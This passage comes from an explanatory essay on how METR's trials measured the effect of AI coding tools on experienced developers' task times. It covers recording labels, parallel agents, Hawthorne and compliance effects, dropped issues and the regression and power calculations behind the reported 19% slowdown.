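People who time themselves may round, forget to stop the clock or guess afterwards. These errors matter most if they differ between conditions. For example, if developers lose track of time while using AI and report only 80 of every 100 minutes, but report their other work accurately, tasks done with AI will appear to take 20% less time than they did.

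To test for this, Becker and colleagues replaced the reported times with the total length of each issue's recordings. AI-allowed issues took 25% longer according to the recordings and 24% longer according to the developers' reports on the same issues. Both figures differ from the overall 19% because they cover only part of the trial. Newman (2025) adds in *Not So Fast* that the elapsed time until developers opened a pull request gave similar results.

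This is good evidence that self-reporting did not create the slowdown, but weaker evidence that the reports were accurate for each issue, because random errors can cancel out in an average. The recordings are also not fully independent of the self-reports, since developers started and stopped them and could have copied the video's length into the form.

### Labelling the recordings

*Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) describes CUPS, an earlier scheme for classifying what programmers do when they work with autocomplete. Researchers who used it found that programmers spent a significant part of their time verifying suggestions. METR needed a scheme that also covered chat tools and agents, where a developer writes a prompt, waits, and may then have to read changes to several files.

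METR hired people who had used Cursor's agent and could program well enough to tell what a developer was doing from a screen recording. It paid them the usual hourly rate for image labelling. It planned to check one in ten of their submissions and pay a $250 bonus to anyone whose timings came close enough to its own.

Labellers took the next video from a list ordered roughly from shortest to longest. They watched it at up to several times normal speed, rewinding where necessary, and noted when each activity began and ended. For videos longer than 20 minutes, they saved their notes in 20-minute chunks. They then went back through the notes and labelled each stretch by activity. For stretches that involved AI, they also recorded the purpose, such as fixing a bug or searching the code, and the model and interface used. METR accepted timings that were a few seconds off but asked labellers to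 avoid errors of ten seconds or more, so the labels have a resolution of about ten seconds. Labellers entered "unknown" when they could not tell what was happening.

The scheme has 27 fine categories, which Becker and colleagues group into eight broad activities:

| Broad activity | Examples |
|---|---|
| Writing code | Adding or editing code by hand |
| Testing and debugging | Running tests, reproducing a bug |
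| Reading and searching | Reading the issue, existing code or documentation |
| Git and environment | Committing changes, setting up the editor |
| Prompting AI | Writing a request to a chat tool or agent |
| Waiting for AI | Watching while the tool generates a response |
| Reviewing AI output | Reading proposed changes, cleaning up accepted code |
| Idle or other | Stepping away, watching an unrelated video |

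Programmers constantly alternate between reading and writing, so METR told labellers to count a whole stretch as writing if the developer was writing for more than half of it. Labellers marked reading separately only when it lasted more than about 30 seconds.

Labellers classify AI suggestions by what eventually happens to them. A suggestion counts as taken if the developer accepts it and keeps most of it, and as rejected if the developer declines it or later undoes the change. When developers tidy AI code they have accepted, the labeller marks this as cleaning, even though it looks just like ordinary editing.

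In this invented 20-minute session, a developer fixes a bug in the way a program reads dates:

| Minutes | What the developer does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Reads the bug report | Reading issue |
| 1–4 | Reads the function that contains the bug | Reading code |
| 4–5 | Asks the agent for a fix | Writing prompt |
| 5–6 | Watches the agent work | Waiting on generation |
| 6–8 | Reads the fix and accepts it | Reading generation; generation taken |
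| 8–10 | Renames variables in the new code | AI code cleaning |
| 10–11 | Asks the agent for a test | Writing prompt |
| 11–13 | Reads the news while the agent works | Unrelated, or waiting on generation |
| 13–14 | Accepts the test, runs into a problem and undoes it | Reading generation; generation rejected |
| 14–17 | Writes a test by hand | Writing tests |
| 17–18 | Runs the tests | Running tests |
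| 18–20 | Commits the change and opens a pull request | Committing; pull request |

Reviewing and cleaning AI output takes five minutes, or a quarter of the session. The labeller must watch past minute 13 to know that the developer rejected the generated test, whereas software that counted accepted suggestions might record a success. The two minutes of news reading could count as waiting or as unrelated activity. METR's instructions have a label for each but no rule for when both apply, so waiting takes up 5% or 15% of this session, depending on the labeller's choice.

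### Where the time went

METR's labellers worked through 128 recordings totalling 143 hours, about 29% of all the time developers spent on issues. Becker and colleagues then excluded recordings that showed forbidden AI use, were broken for more than 10% of their length, or differed in length from the reported time by more than 20%. This left 74 recordings (84 hours), 44 of them of issues where AI was allowed.

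The 54 exclusions are a sign that the data for individual issues were rough. Forbidden AI use accounts for at most three of them, so nearly all the rest had broken video or a large mismatch with the reported time. Where there was a mismatch, the developer may have misreported the time or done some of the work without recording it.

When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for or reading information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning AI output, 4% waiting for it, and some writing prompts. They were also idle for a somewhat larger share of the time. The 74 recordings average 68 minutes, so these percentages come to roughly six minutes of reviewing and cleaning and three minutes of waiting per issue.

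Shares of time can mislead when one condition takes longer overall. If an issue takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, and testing takes 20 minutes in each case, testing falls from 20% of the total to 17%. Newman allowed for this when reading METR's chart and concluded that testing, debugging, and work with Git and the development environment took about as long in both conditions. With AI, developers saved a moderate amount of time on writing code and looking things up, but lost more to prompting, waiting and reviewing. Newman also found considerably more idle time with AI, and suggests that waiting for a tool may make people lose their flow.

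*Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) gives a similar breakdown for programmers who use software that reads the screen aloud. They spent an average of 61 minutes on the study's tasks, including 11.7 minutes reviewing the assistant's responses and 7.5 minutes prompting. Reviewing took about 19% of their time, twice the share in METR's recordings, but the people and tasks were very different, so the gap is weak evidence about AI tools in general. The study also separates the programmer's work from the assistant's, attributing 38 of about 44 minutes of programming activity to human effort. METR's scheme doesn't make this distinction, which becomes important once an agent can work while its user does something else.

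### What the labels leave out

The labelled recordings are mostly of short issues. METR began labelling early in the trial and gave priority to shorter recordings so it could label more of them. The average issue took two hours, nearly twice as long as the average recording in the analysis.

Labelling only the shorter recordings can hide tasks that AI slowed down, because AI can affect how long a recording is. Suppose two bugs would each take an hour to fix by hand. With AI, one takes 45 minutes and the other takes three hours, because the developer keeps trying new prompts. If labellers only have time for recordings under two hours, they will miss the second bug. Newman reports that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from METR's chart, partly because short videos cost less to label. The chart therefore probably understates the time developers spent struggling with AI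 output in the trial as a whole. Labelling a random sample of recordings, or random ten-minute segments from all of them, would avoid this bias for the same money.

Many developers also did not record their screens while making small changes after a review. The breakdown therefore mostly describes the work up to the pull request. If AI-assisted code needed more small corrections after review, much of that time would be missing from the labels but still included in the reported times.

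Even a complete breakdown would not identify the cause of the slowdown. Six minutes spent reviewing AI output may replace ten minutes of writing the same code, so developers can spend a large share of their time on review and still save time. Conversely, if an agent introduces a bug that takes the developer 40 minutes to track down, the labeller records that time as testing and debugging, even though the agent caused it.

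Waiting time is an example of how limited these inferences are. If AI-allowed issues took 19% longer and 4% of that time was waiting, instant responses would reduce the slowdown to about 14% (1.19 × 0.96 ≈ 1.14). This assumes that the 4% applies to the whole trial and that shorter waits would change nothing else. But faster responses might also save time by keeping developers from getting distracted by other websites, or encourage them to try more prompts, which could add time.

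### What idle time means

A still screen can mean the developer has stepped away, is reading something on a phone, or is working out how to fix a bug. METR's scheme has separate labels for thinking and for stepping away, but the labeller has to guess between them from the screen alone, so some of the idle time may be productive work.

Interviews with people who use agents every day suggest that all of these are common. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked 12 engineers, designers and researchers at a large technology company about recent times they had waited for an agent. Eleven switched to other work, and seven used their phones or social media. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and some planned their next steps in their heads. One user said a run could finish "within five seconds, or like an hour", which made it hard to decide what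 to do in the meantime.

People who switched tasks often stayed away longer than they intended. A two-minute wait could therefore turn into ten minutes on social media, and METR's labellers might record most of that as idle time even though the wait had prompted it. One METR participant spent waits on Twitter, while another said he never waited more than about 20 seconds.

Researchers have to decide whether to include idle time in the outcome. If a tool regularly leads people to drift away from their work, the lost time is part of the tool's effect. But if they rest during a wait instead of taking a break later, counting the wait makes the tool look slower than it is. Reporting the effect both with and without idle time would show how much the result depends on this choice. Researchers could also show developers a few idle stretches from their recordings on the day they were made and ask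 what they had been doing.

### How parallel agents break the measure

The time for one issue is easy to define if the developer finishes it before starting another. According to Newman, none of the developers in the early-2025 trial had adopted agents such as Claude Code, but by the late-2025 trial some were doing unrelated work while an agent ran. METR considers the resulting timing errors less severe than that trial's selection effects, but still regards the times as unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

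Suppose a developer has two issues. Issue A is AI-allowed and would take 30 minutes by hand. Issue B is AI-disallowed and takes 40 minutes. The developer works on them like this:

| Minutes | Developer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Describes issue A to the agent | Not running |
| 5–25 | Works on issue B by hand | Works on issue A |
| 25–35 | Reviews the agent's work and finishes issue A | Not running |
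| 35–60 | Returns to issue B and finishes it | Not running |

Issue B takes 45 minutes of work instead of 40, because the developer needs five minutes to pick up the thread after the interruption. The time for each issue depends on how the researchers measure it:

| Way of working and measure | Issue A | Issue B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both by hand, one after the other | 30 min | 40 min | 70 min |
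| Agent on A, developer waits for it | 35 min | 40 min | 75 min |
| In parallel, elapsed time | 35 min | 55 min | 90 min |
| In parallel, active time | 15 min | 45 min | 60 min |

AI makes issue A take 17% longer when measured by elapsed time, but half as long when measured by active time. The developer actually finishes both issues in 60 minutes instead of 70, a saving of 14%. Elapsed time counts half an hour twice, so the two issues appear to take 90 minutes of a 60-minute session. Active time adds up correctly, but it assigns the time lost to the interruption to issue B. Issue B is AI-disallowed, so this makes work without AI look slower and exaggerates the benefit of AI.

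### Ways to measure parallel work

METR's instructions already ask for active time, and in this example the correct answers are 15 and 45 minutes. But active time is hard to track, and a developer who switches among three agents every few minutes will probably estimate it from memory at the end. A timer with one button for each issue would help if developers remembered to press it. Labellers could also mark which issue is on the screen, although they could not tell which one the developer was thinking about.

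Agent logs would require less effort from participants. In its analysis of seven staff members' Claude Code transcripts, METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each window in which the person had typed at least one message. It counted a window only once, even if the person wrote to two agents in it. For example, if windows start on the hour, messages at 9:01, 9:04 and 9:23 count as 20 minutes.

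The method is crude for short periods. A ten-second reply counts as ten minutes, while half an hour spent reading an agent's code without typing isn't counted. An agent may also start another agent and send it instructions that look like a person typed them, although METR found no obvious cases among 100 messages from its most advanced user. Counting shared windows once gives a sensible total for the day but doesn't divide the time between issues.

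Agent logs also cannot time both conditions of a randomized trial, because developers produce none when they work without AI. Researchers would have to time the AI-disallowed issues another way, and any difference in how the two methods measure time would look like an effect of AI. Logs are therefore more useful for checking reported times on AI-allowed issues than for replacing them. Editor activity and other records that exist in both conditions could provide a fairer comparison.

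The simplest remedy is to forbid parallel work. Each issue then has a clear start and end, so researchers can compare the times directly. But developers have to sit through waits they would normally use for something else. In the example, a trial with this rule would show that AI makes issue A take 17% longer. That is correct for someone who needs issue A finished and has nothing else to do, but it leaves out the gain the developer would get on an ordinary day.

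METR's transcripts suggest that this would affect some people far more than others. The staff member with the largest estimated time savings averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once on active days, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Across the group, people who ran more agents at once tended to have larger estimated savings. METR concludes that trials in which developers do one issue at a time may understate AI's effect, but cautions that the extra work people do in parallel may be less valuable. Counting agents also misses some overlapping work, because someone with a single agent may do other work by hand while it runs.

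When developers work on several tasks in parallel, it may be better to time the whole batch, so that researchers don't have to divide each minute between tasks. *ParallelPilot* (2026) did this in a test of a tool for coordinating several coding agents. Fourteen of 16 participants finished all six tasks with the tool, compared with eight without it. Among those who finished both times, the average time fell from 16.3 minutes to 13.8 with the tool. But that comparison covers at most eight people, because the others didn't finish without the tool. Researchers can avoid losing the slowest participants by fixing the time instead and measuring how much each person completes, as METR did in its later pilot, which gave everyone eight hours.

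If a trial of real issues used batches, all the issues in a batch would be assigned to the same condition. An agent could then no longer interrupt AI-disallowed work, but the trial would have fewer independent assignments. If researchers keep assigning issues individually, they should ask for active time, record when each issue starts and ends, and note which issues overlap. They can then check whether the estimated effect changes when they leave out the overlapping issues, though agents may help most on those issues.

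## Compliance, unfinished tasks and the Hawthorne effect

Random assignment gives the AI-allowed and AI-disallowed conditions similar issues, but developers can still work on those issues in ways that distort the comparison. Developers always know whether they may use AI, because a coding assistant has no equivalent of a placebo. In METR's early-2025 trial, they also knew that METR was studying AI and might watch recordings of their work. This knowledge may have changed how they worked. Developers may also use AI when it is disallowed, give up on an issue, or do a more thorough job in one condition than in the other.

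### Evidence for the Hawthorne effect

The Hawthorne effect is a change in people's behaviour caused by knowing they are being studied. It is named after a telephone equipment factory near Chicago, where researchers began varying the lighting in 1924 to see whether brighter light made workers more productive. According to the usual story, output rose after every change, even when the researchers dimmed the lights, because the workers were responding to the attention.

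The original data do not support this story. In *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, Levitt and List (2009) analysed records they had found, which most scholars thought had been destroyed. The researchers at the factory had made all their lighting changes on Mondays. Output rose on those Mondays compared with the days before, but it rose just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same. Output also fell when the experiments paused for the summer, but the season is a more likely cause than the loss of attention, because in the second summer output also fell in two rooms where the experiments had ended the year before.

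Levitt and List did find weak signs of a subtler effect. Output was 3–4% higher during periods of experimentation than before the experiments began, but the difference disappeared when they controlled for month-to-month changes. In *Shining New Light on the Hawthorne Illumination Experiments*, Izawa, French and Hedge (2011) worked from copies of the records at Cornell University and judged all three lighting experiments seriously flawed.

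Better evidence comes from studies that set out to measure the effect. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, found 19 such studies, all but one in the health sciences. Twelve reported a statistically significant effect of some kind. Pooling the studies with yes-or-no outcomes gave an odds ratio of 1.17, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.06 to 1.30. At that ratio, if half of people would do something when nobody is studying them, about 54% would do it in a study. The five randomized trials in this pool gave a smaller odds ratio of 1.06, with a confidence interval that includes 1, meaning no effect.

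McCambridge and colleagues conclude that taking part in research can change behaviour, but that the size of the change depends on the task and setting. Their review therefore offers no standard figure for correcting the results of a trial of programmers. They also suspect that researchers most often invoke the Hawthorne effect after the fact, to explain surprising or disappointing results. Anyone who explains METR's slowdown this way would need to say what developers did differently because of the study, and why that made AI-allowed issues in particular take longer.

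### When being studied biases the comparison

A reaction to being studied does little harm if it is equally strong in both conditions. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022) describe a possible case in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*. Their earlier trial tested whether posters and pamphlets in doctors' waiting rooms led more patients to get a flu vaccine. Vaccination rose in both groups while public health data showed a decline. If the trial itself caused the rise, it made vaccination rates look unusually high, but the comparison between the groups could still be fair.

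In a trial of AI tools, let R be the time developers take with AI allowed, divided by the time they take with AI disallowed, when nobody is studying them. Suppose that taking part in the trial multiplies their times by a on AI-allowed issues and by d on AI-disallowed issues. The trial then measures

R × (a/d).

The possibility of being watched may multiply completion time by a when AI is allowed and by d when it is disallowed. If developers take 10% less time in both conditions, a and d are both 0.9 and cancel out. If they take 10% less time only when AI is disallowed, a/d is 1/0.9, and a tool that has no effect appears to increase completion time by 11%.

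The same formula gives the size of reaction needed to explain the early-2025 result, a measured ratio of 1.19. If the AI tools really had no effect, a/d would have to be 1.19. If they cut completion time by 24%, as developers had forecast, a/d would have to be 1.19/0.76, or about 1.57. A modest reaction could therefore account for much of the slowdown, but only a very large one could hide the time savings that developers expected.

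### Using AI more than usual

Developers in a study of AI may use it more than they otherwise would, out of curiosity or because they think the researchers want to see it. METR told participants to use AI only as much as they found helpful. But it also called the project the "METR Human Uplift Pilot" and suggested they might like to know whether AI sped them up. One participant later wrote that they had not believed METR wanted any particular result.

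Becker and colleagues report that several developers said the experiment had sometimes led them to overuse AI in unproductive ways. In *Using AI in the development of stdlib*, Philipp Burckhardt admits to having been "a bit overeager" about using AI on every issue where it was allowed, partly to learn Cursor. On one issue, Cursor's agent wrote a rule for checking code style almost perfectly at the first attempt. On another, it made no progress while Burckhardt kept asking it to fix the same bug, when it would have been better to throw the code away. Another participant enjoyed turning repetitive work into a game of getting the agent to do everything, but doubted that this was faster.

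Developers who use AI more than usual to impress researchers can make it look slower than it is in ordinary work. For example, a developer might spend 35 minutes getting an agent to fix a small bug that they would normally fix by hand in 20. Burckhardt argues that this extra use should have made AI look faster, so it can't explain a slowdown, but that is true only if the extra use saved time.

After the trial, METR asked developers whether they had used AI as normal, experimented with it, or used it as much as possible. Becker and colleagues describe the results inconsistently. In a chart caption, they write that developers who experimented or used AI as much as possible slowed down more than those who used it normally. In the main discussion they see no clear effect, and in a summary table they call the slowdowns similar. With only 16 developers split among three answers, the sample is too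 small to show which description is right. The developers also chose how much to use AI, so those who used it heavily may have differed in other ways.

Overuse also happens outside trials. Quentin Anthony, the participant whose issues took 38% less time with AI, compares language models to a "big dopamine shortcut button" in a post quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*. Developers keep pressing it because it might solve the whole problem at once. If they also overuse AI in their ordinary work, the lost time is a real effect of having access to AI, and the trial's estimate should include it.

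Researchers can check whether the study causes overuse by comparing developers' AI usage records from before and during it. A sudden rise when the trial begins is a warning sign, although it may only mean that the researchers gave the developer a new tool. They can also ask after each AI-allowed issue whether the developer would have used AI on it outside the study. Letting developers use the tool for a few weeks before timing begins would give some of the novelty time to wear off.

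### Working differently on camera

Recording developers' screens may make them concentrate harder. One participant wrote that they did not get distracted or open other tabs, because someone was always watching. Another said they often lost the time AI saved them because they browsed social media for longer than a prompt took to run, but had been more conscientious during the trial. Recording will make AI look faster in a trial than in ordinary use if it mainly prevents these lapses while an agent is working, but slower if it mainly prevents distraction during long stretches of manual coding.

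Burckhardt argues that recording and timing one issue at a time forced developers to watch the agent when they could have been doing something else. METR's rules did not require this, and developers sometimes worked on several issues at once. But a developer can easily feel obliged to stay with an issue while recording it.

METR asked about both recording and focus in its exit interviews. Developers broadly reported that recording their screens, using a different editor and logging their work had not affected them much. But people may not notice such changes in themselves, so a randomized test would be more convincing. Researchers could randomize which issues are recorded, independently of which issues allow AI. If AI's measured effect differs between recorded and unrecorded issues, recording is influencing the result. However, researchers could then no longer use recordings to check every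 issue for forbidden AI use.

Forecasts may also affect how people work. McCambridge and colleagues point out that being asked about a behaviour can make people think about it in new ways. Developers in METR's trial forecast a time for each issue under each condition, and some may have treated the forecast as a target. Forecasts were 24% shorter on average with AI, so those developers would have felt more pressure to hurry on AI-allowed issues. This would make AI look faster, but the trial found that AI slowed developers down. Researchers can reduce the risk by collecting forecasts well in advance and not showing them again when work begins.

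### Trying harder without AI

People sometimes change their behaviour because they are in a control group. The World Bank's Development Impact blog calls this the John Henry effect, after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. An experienced maintainer might want to show that they can manage without AI, which would shorten the time spent on AI-disallowed issues and make AI look slower by comparison. A developer who resents losing a favourite tool may instead work less enthusiastically, which would have the opposite effect.

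The effort ratings that METR collected for each finished issue could partly show whether developers worked harder on AI-disallowed issues to prove something, but higher ratings on those issues might only mean that AI makes work easier. A better test would use developers who already do much of their work without AI. Researchers could ask them to forecast and time some ordinary issues before telling them about the comparison with AI. If the same developers then beat their forecasts by much more on AI-disallowed issues in the trial than they did on the ordinary issues, they are probably making a special effort. To discourage this, researchers can withhold interim results until everyone has finished and avoid presenting the trial as a contest.

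### AI use on AI-disallowed issues

Becker and colleagues found AI use in three of 54 labelled recordings of AI-disallowed issues, or about 6%, and at least one case appeared accidental. With so few recordings, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 15%. Developers also used no AI in 16.4% of the valid recordings of AI-allowed issues. Both kinds of noncompliance make the two conditions more alike.

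To illustrate how this dilutes the estimate, suppose every issue takes 100 minutes without AI, and developers use AI on 84% of AI-allowed issues. The table shows the change in completion time that a trial would measure for two hypothetical tools.

| Share of AI-disallowed issues on which developers use AI | Tool that adds 25% when used | Tool that saves 50% when used |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +21% | −42% |
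| 6% | +19% | −40% |
| 30% | +13% | −32% |

In the middle row, issues done with the slower tool take 125 minutes. AI-allowed issues average 121 minutes (84% at 125 and 16% at 100), and AI-disallowed issues average 101.5. Their ratio is 1.19, which happens to match the early-2025 result. If that trial resembled the example, the breaches reduced the measured slowdown by only about two percentage points.

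Training slides from J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomized trials of anti-poverty programmes, describe two estimates for trials with partial compliance. The intention-to-treat effect compares the conditions as assigned, whether or not people followed the rules. In the example, it is 121 minus 101.5, or 19.5 minutes. The local average treatment effect is the effect of the treatment on units that receive it only because of their assignment. To calculate it, researchers divide the 19.5 minutes by the difference in AI use between the conditions, 84% minus 6%, or 78 percentage points. The result is 25 minutes, the true effect of using the tool. This calculation works only if permission to use AI affects completion time only through actual use.

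Breaking the rule against AI biases the estimate more when developers do it because they are stuck. Suppose nine out of ten issues take 100 minutes without AI and 110 with it, while the tenth takes 400 without AI and 100 with it. If developers use AI whenever it is allowed and never when it is disallowed, AI-disallowed issues average 130 minutes and AI-allowed issues average 109, a saving of 16%. If they break the rule only on the tenth issue, the AI-disallowed average falls to 100 minutes, and AI appears to increase completion time by 9%. Removing that issue from the AI-disallowed condition doesn't help, because the other nine also average 100 minutes. A low rate of breaches is therefore reassuring only if they happened on ordinary issues.

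Preventing breaches of the assigned condition is better than correcting for them later. Some participants in the early-2025 trial used VS Code for AI-disallowed issues and Cursor for the others, to avoid triggering AI features by accident. Researchers can ask everyone to do something similar, or to keep a separate editor profile with AI switched off. They should also check a random sample of recordings, since the ones METR labelled were mostly short. People can still use AI on a phone or another computer, so researchers should make it easy to report a breach without losing pay, and ask what prompted it.

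### Issues that developers did not finish

Randomization balances the issues that researchers assign, but completion times exist only for those that developers finish. Suppose a developer has eight AI-disallowed issues that take an hour each and two that take four hours, for an average of 96 minutes. If AI saves 20% on every issue, a similar AI-allowed list averages 77 minutes. But if the developer gives up on the two long AI-disallowed issues, the rest average 60 minutes, and AI appears to increase completion time by 28%.

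J-PAL illustrates the same problem with a school feeding programme that brings undernourished children back to class. Researchers who measured only the children at school could find that they were smaller on average where the programme was working. Similarly, AI can look slow in a trial that measures only finished issues if it helps developers finish difficult ones they would otherwise abandon.

Participants in the early-2025 trial agreed to complete every issue they were assigned, but some ran out of time. Becker and colleagues report that three developers left seven AI-disallowed issues undone and four developers left six AI-allowed ones. These numbers are nearly equal, which suggests that AI had little to do with it. Becker and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the developers who had left issues undone:

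| Developers included | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| All 16 | +19% |
| Those with no undone AI-disallowed issues | +42% |
| Those with no undone AI-allowed issues | +21% |
| Those with no undone issues of either kind | +21% |

The slowdown appears in every group, but the estimates are unstable. Leaving out three developers more than doubled the slowdown, to 42%, and then leaving out the other developers who had unfinished issues brought it back to 21%.

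The main analysis averages the logarithms of completion times, which limits the influence of very long issues. By a rough calculation, adding the seven undone AI-disallowed issues to the 110 that developers finished would eliminate the slowdown only if the seven took about 18 times as long as comparable finished ones. Few issues of the kind METR asked for could take that long. The calculation assumes that the six undone AI-allowed issues were typical.

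Developers deliberately dropped another 24 issues, and these are a greater concern. They found 11 too hard to implement, five were no longer relevant, and other people had already implemented three. Becker and colleagues report the reasons for dropping these issues but not which condition they were in. If all 11 hard issues were AI-disallowed, they and the seven undone issues would have needed to take only about 3.4 times as long as comparable finished issues to eliminate the slowdown. An issue that an expert abandons as too hard could easily take that long.

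Nothing suggests that the split was that lopsided. Developers said they had not dropped issues because of the AI condition, and Becker and colleagues reviewed each dropped issue and agreed. But a developer may sincerely call an issue too hard without considering whether AI would have made it manageable. The risk has since grown, because some developers in the late-2025 trial were less likely to finish issues if they couldn't use AI.

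The clearest warning signs of bias from dropped issues are a higher dropout rate in one condition and longer forecasts for the dropped issues than for the finished ones. A trial should therefore publish the condition, forecast and outcome of every assigned issue. Developers should record how long they worked before giving up. An issue abandoned after three hours would have taken more than three hours to finish, and statistical methods for incomplete times can use that information. Researchers can also pay developers to return to a random sample of dropped issues under the original condition.

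### Differences in scope and quality

Two developers can finish the same issue but deliver different amounts of work. Suppose an issue takes 100 minutes without AI and 110 with it, but the developer spends 20 of those 110 minutes on extra tests that they would have skipped without AI. The trial would show a 10% slowdown, even though the original work took 10% less time with AI.

The size of the finished code gives some indication of whether this happened. In the early-2025 trial, AI-allowed issues had 47% more code per forecast hour, but the p-value is 0.16, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Becker and colleagues also warn that they could not separate the code that developers and their AI tools wrote from files generated by automated systems.

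It can be hard to tell whether AI caused an issue to grow. One participant forecast that an AI-allowed issue about slow tests would take 30 minutes, but it took more than four hours and led to five pull requests. AI may have encouraged the developer to attempt more, or the problem may have been larger than it looked. The same developer needed three pull requests for one of their AI-disallowed issues.

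Lower quality would have the opposite effect, because developers can save time by submitting worse code. Reviewers ask for more changes when code is poor, so the time developers spend on changes after review is a useful check on quality. In the early-2025 trial, these changes took an average of six minutes longer on AI-allowed issues, or about 5% of a two-hour issue. Even if that difference is real, it would account for only a small part of the slowdown. Completion times already include the time developers spent fixing flaws that reviewers caught.

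About 12% of the finished issues (27) had not gone through review by the end of the trial. They were evenly balanced between the conditions and had similar forecasts. Becker and colleagues tested what would happen if each unreviewed issue in one condition needed an hour of further changes and those in the other needed none. The slowdown stayed between 14% and 23% whichever condition got the extra hour.

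These times do not reflect flaws that reviewers miss. Every participant reported submitting only high-quality pull requests, and 75% reported reading every line of AI-generated code they used. Becker and colleagues also saw no obvious difference in quality between the conditions, but both they and the developers knew which pull requests came from AI-allowed issues.

Burckhardt suggests asking experts to review pull requests without knowing whether AI was involved, and measuring the number of review rounds, the time spent in review and how easy the code is to maintain. Reviewers may recognize AI-written code from its style, so they should also guess whether AI was used, which would show how well the blinding worked. They could compare each pull request with the issue's original description and mark any work that goes beyond it. Researchers could then use the screen recordings to estimate how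 long the extra work took, and report the effect of AI with and without that work included.

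## Estimating the effect and testing explanations

METR's early-2025 trial ended with 246 finished issues, each with a forecast, a condition and a completion time. Becker and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much allowing AI changed completion times. They found that issues took longer when AI was allowed, and then looked for reasons.

### The regression

The main analysis fits this equation:

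log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε.

T is the time an issue took. AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI and 0 if not, and β is the effect of allowing it. F is the developer's forecast of how long the issue would take without AI. α sets the general level of the times, and δ describes how they rise with the forecasts. An issue with twice the forecast typically takes twice as long if δ is 1, and about 1.7 times as long if δ is 0.8. The error, ε, covers everything else that makes an issue quick or slow, such as a hidden bug.

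The equation uses logarithms because AI is more likely to change times by a proportion than by a fixed number of minutes. A tool that cuts the time for every issue by a fifth saves six minutes on a half-hour issue and 48 minutes on a four-hour one, but lowers the natural logarithm of the time by 0.22 in both cases. Logarithms also help because many issues are short and a few are very long. On the log scale, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from four hours to eight, so the long issues can't dominate the result.

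Adjusting for developers' forecasts reduces noise. Issues differ greatly in size, and without the forecasts all of that variation would end up in the error. Developers made their forecasts before random assignment, so the condition could not influence them, and adjusting for them does not remove any of AI's effect.

Adjusting for something measured after random assignment can introduce bias. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes and 100 lines of code by hand, and 120 minutes and 200 lines with AI. If researchers adjusted for lines of code, they would compare the job done with AI to a 200-line job done by hand, which takes about 200 minutes. AI would seem to save 40% of the time when it had added 20%.

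*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalyses METR's public data with and without the forecasts. On the log scale, including the forecasts narrows the confidence interval by about 12%, as much as nearly 30% more issues would have.

### From β to a percentage

The proportional change in completion time is e^β − 1. In the early-2025 trial, β was about 0.174, so issues took 19% longer with AI allowed. β itself is close to the proportional change only when it is small. A β of 0.5 means 65% more time, and a β of −0.5 means 39% less.

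The standard error of β, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance, was about 0.079. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.019 to 0.329, which converts to +2% to +39%. Because the interval is symmetric on the log scale, it reaches further above 19% than below it in percentages. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect.

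The ratio e^β compares geometric means, which are averages taken on the log scale. It matches the change in the ordinary average only if the errors have the same spread in both conditions. Suppose two issues take 60 minutes each without AI, while two similar issues take 30 and 120 minutes with it. The geometric mean is 60 minutes in both conditions, so β is zero, but total time is 25% higher with AI, at 150 minutes instead of 120.

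Becker and colleagues reported no sign of unequal spread in the errors in the first version of their paper. Lijo finds that the errors varied slightly more when AI was allowed, with a standard deviation of 0.66 against 0.60 on the log scale, but this difference could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real and the log times are normally distributed, a 19% increase in the geometric mean time corresponds to an increase of about 23% in the ordinary mean.

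### Why the raw averages show 34%

The average AI-allowed issue took 34% longer than the average AI-disallowed one. Becker and colleagues report this figure too, and attribute the difference from their main result to the longer forecasts for the AI-allowed issues. Lijo's reanalysis shows that the type of average also matters:

| | Adjusted for forecasts | Not adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric means | +19% | +23% |
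| Ordinary means | +24% | +34% |

Adjusting for the forecasts lowers the estimate from 34% to 24%, and switching to geometric means lowers it to 19%. For the 24% figure, Lijo used Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood, a regression method that models the average time instead of the average logarithm of time.

The adjusted figures are better because the AI-allowed issues were harder only by chance in the random assignment. The choice between 19% and 24% depends on what the reader wants to know. Lijo recommends ordinary means, because a manager who wants to know how many hours AI will save or add needs the total. A developer deciding how to tackle a typical issue will learn more from the geometric mean, which is also less sensitive to a few very long issues.

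Geometric means can show AI slowing developers down when ordinary means show it speeding them up. Suppose AI lengthens a 30-minute issue to 45 minutes and shortens a four-hour issue to three. The geometric mean rises by 6%, but the ordinary mean falls by 17%. Lijo found little evidence in the early-2025 trial that AI's effect depended on an issue's length. In the late-2025 trial, whose estimates METR considers unreliable, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI by geometric means and 25% less by ordinary means. Researchers should choose one summary before they see the data and name it when they report the result.

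### How many issues a trial needs

The early-2025 result also shows how large a trial must be to detect smaller effects. In a comparison of two groups, the standard error is approximately

σ × √(1/136 + 1/110) = 0.128 × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and 136 and 110 are the numbers of AI-allowed and AI-disallowed issues. With a standard error of 0.079, σ is about 0.62. If the errors are roughly normal on the log scale, about two-thirds of issues that should take 100 minutes will take between 54 and 186. Even with forecasts, individual completion times are very hard to predict.

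Researchers usually want at least 80% power, which means that if the effect is real, four trials in five will find it statistically significant. For that, the true β must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The first 1.96 are the threshold for significance, and the other 0.84 ensure that 80% of estimates pass it. A 10% saving is a β of −0.1054. If half of n issues are in each condition, the standard error is 2σ/√n, so

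n = (2 × 2.8 × 0.616 / 0.1054)² ≈ 1,070.

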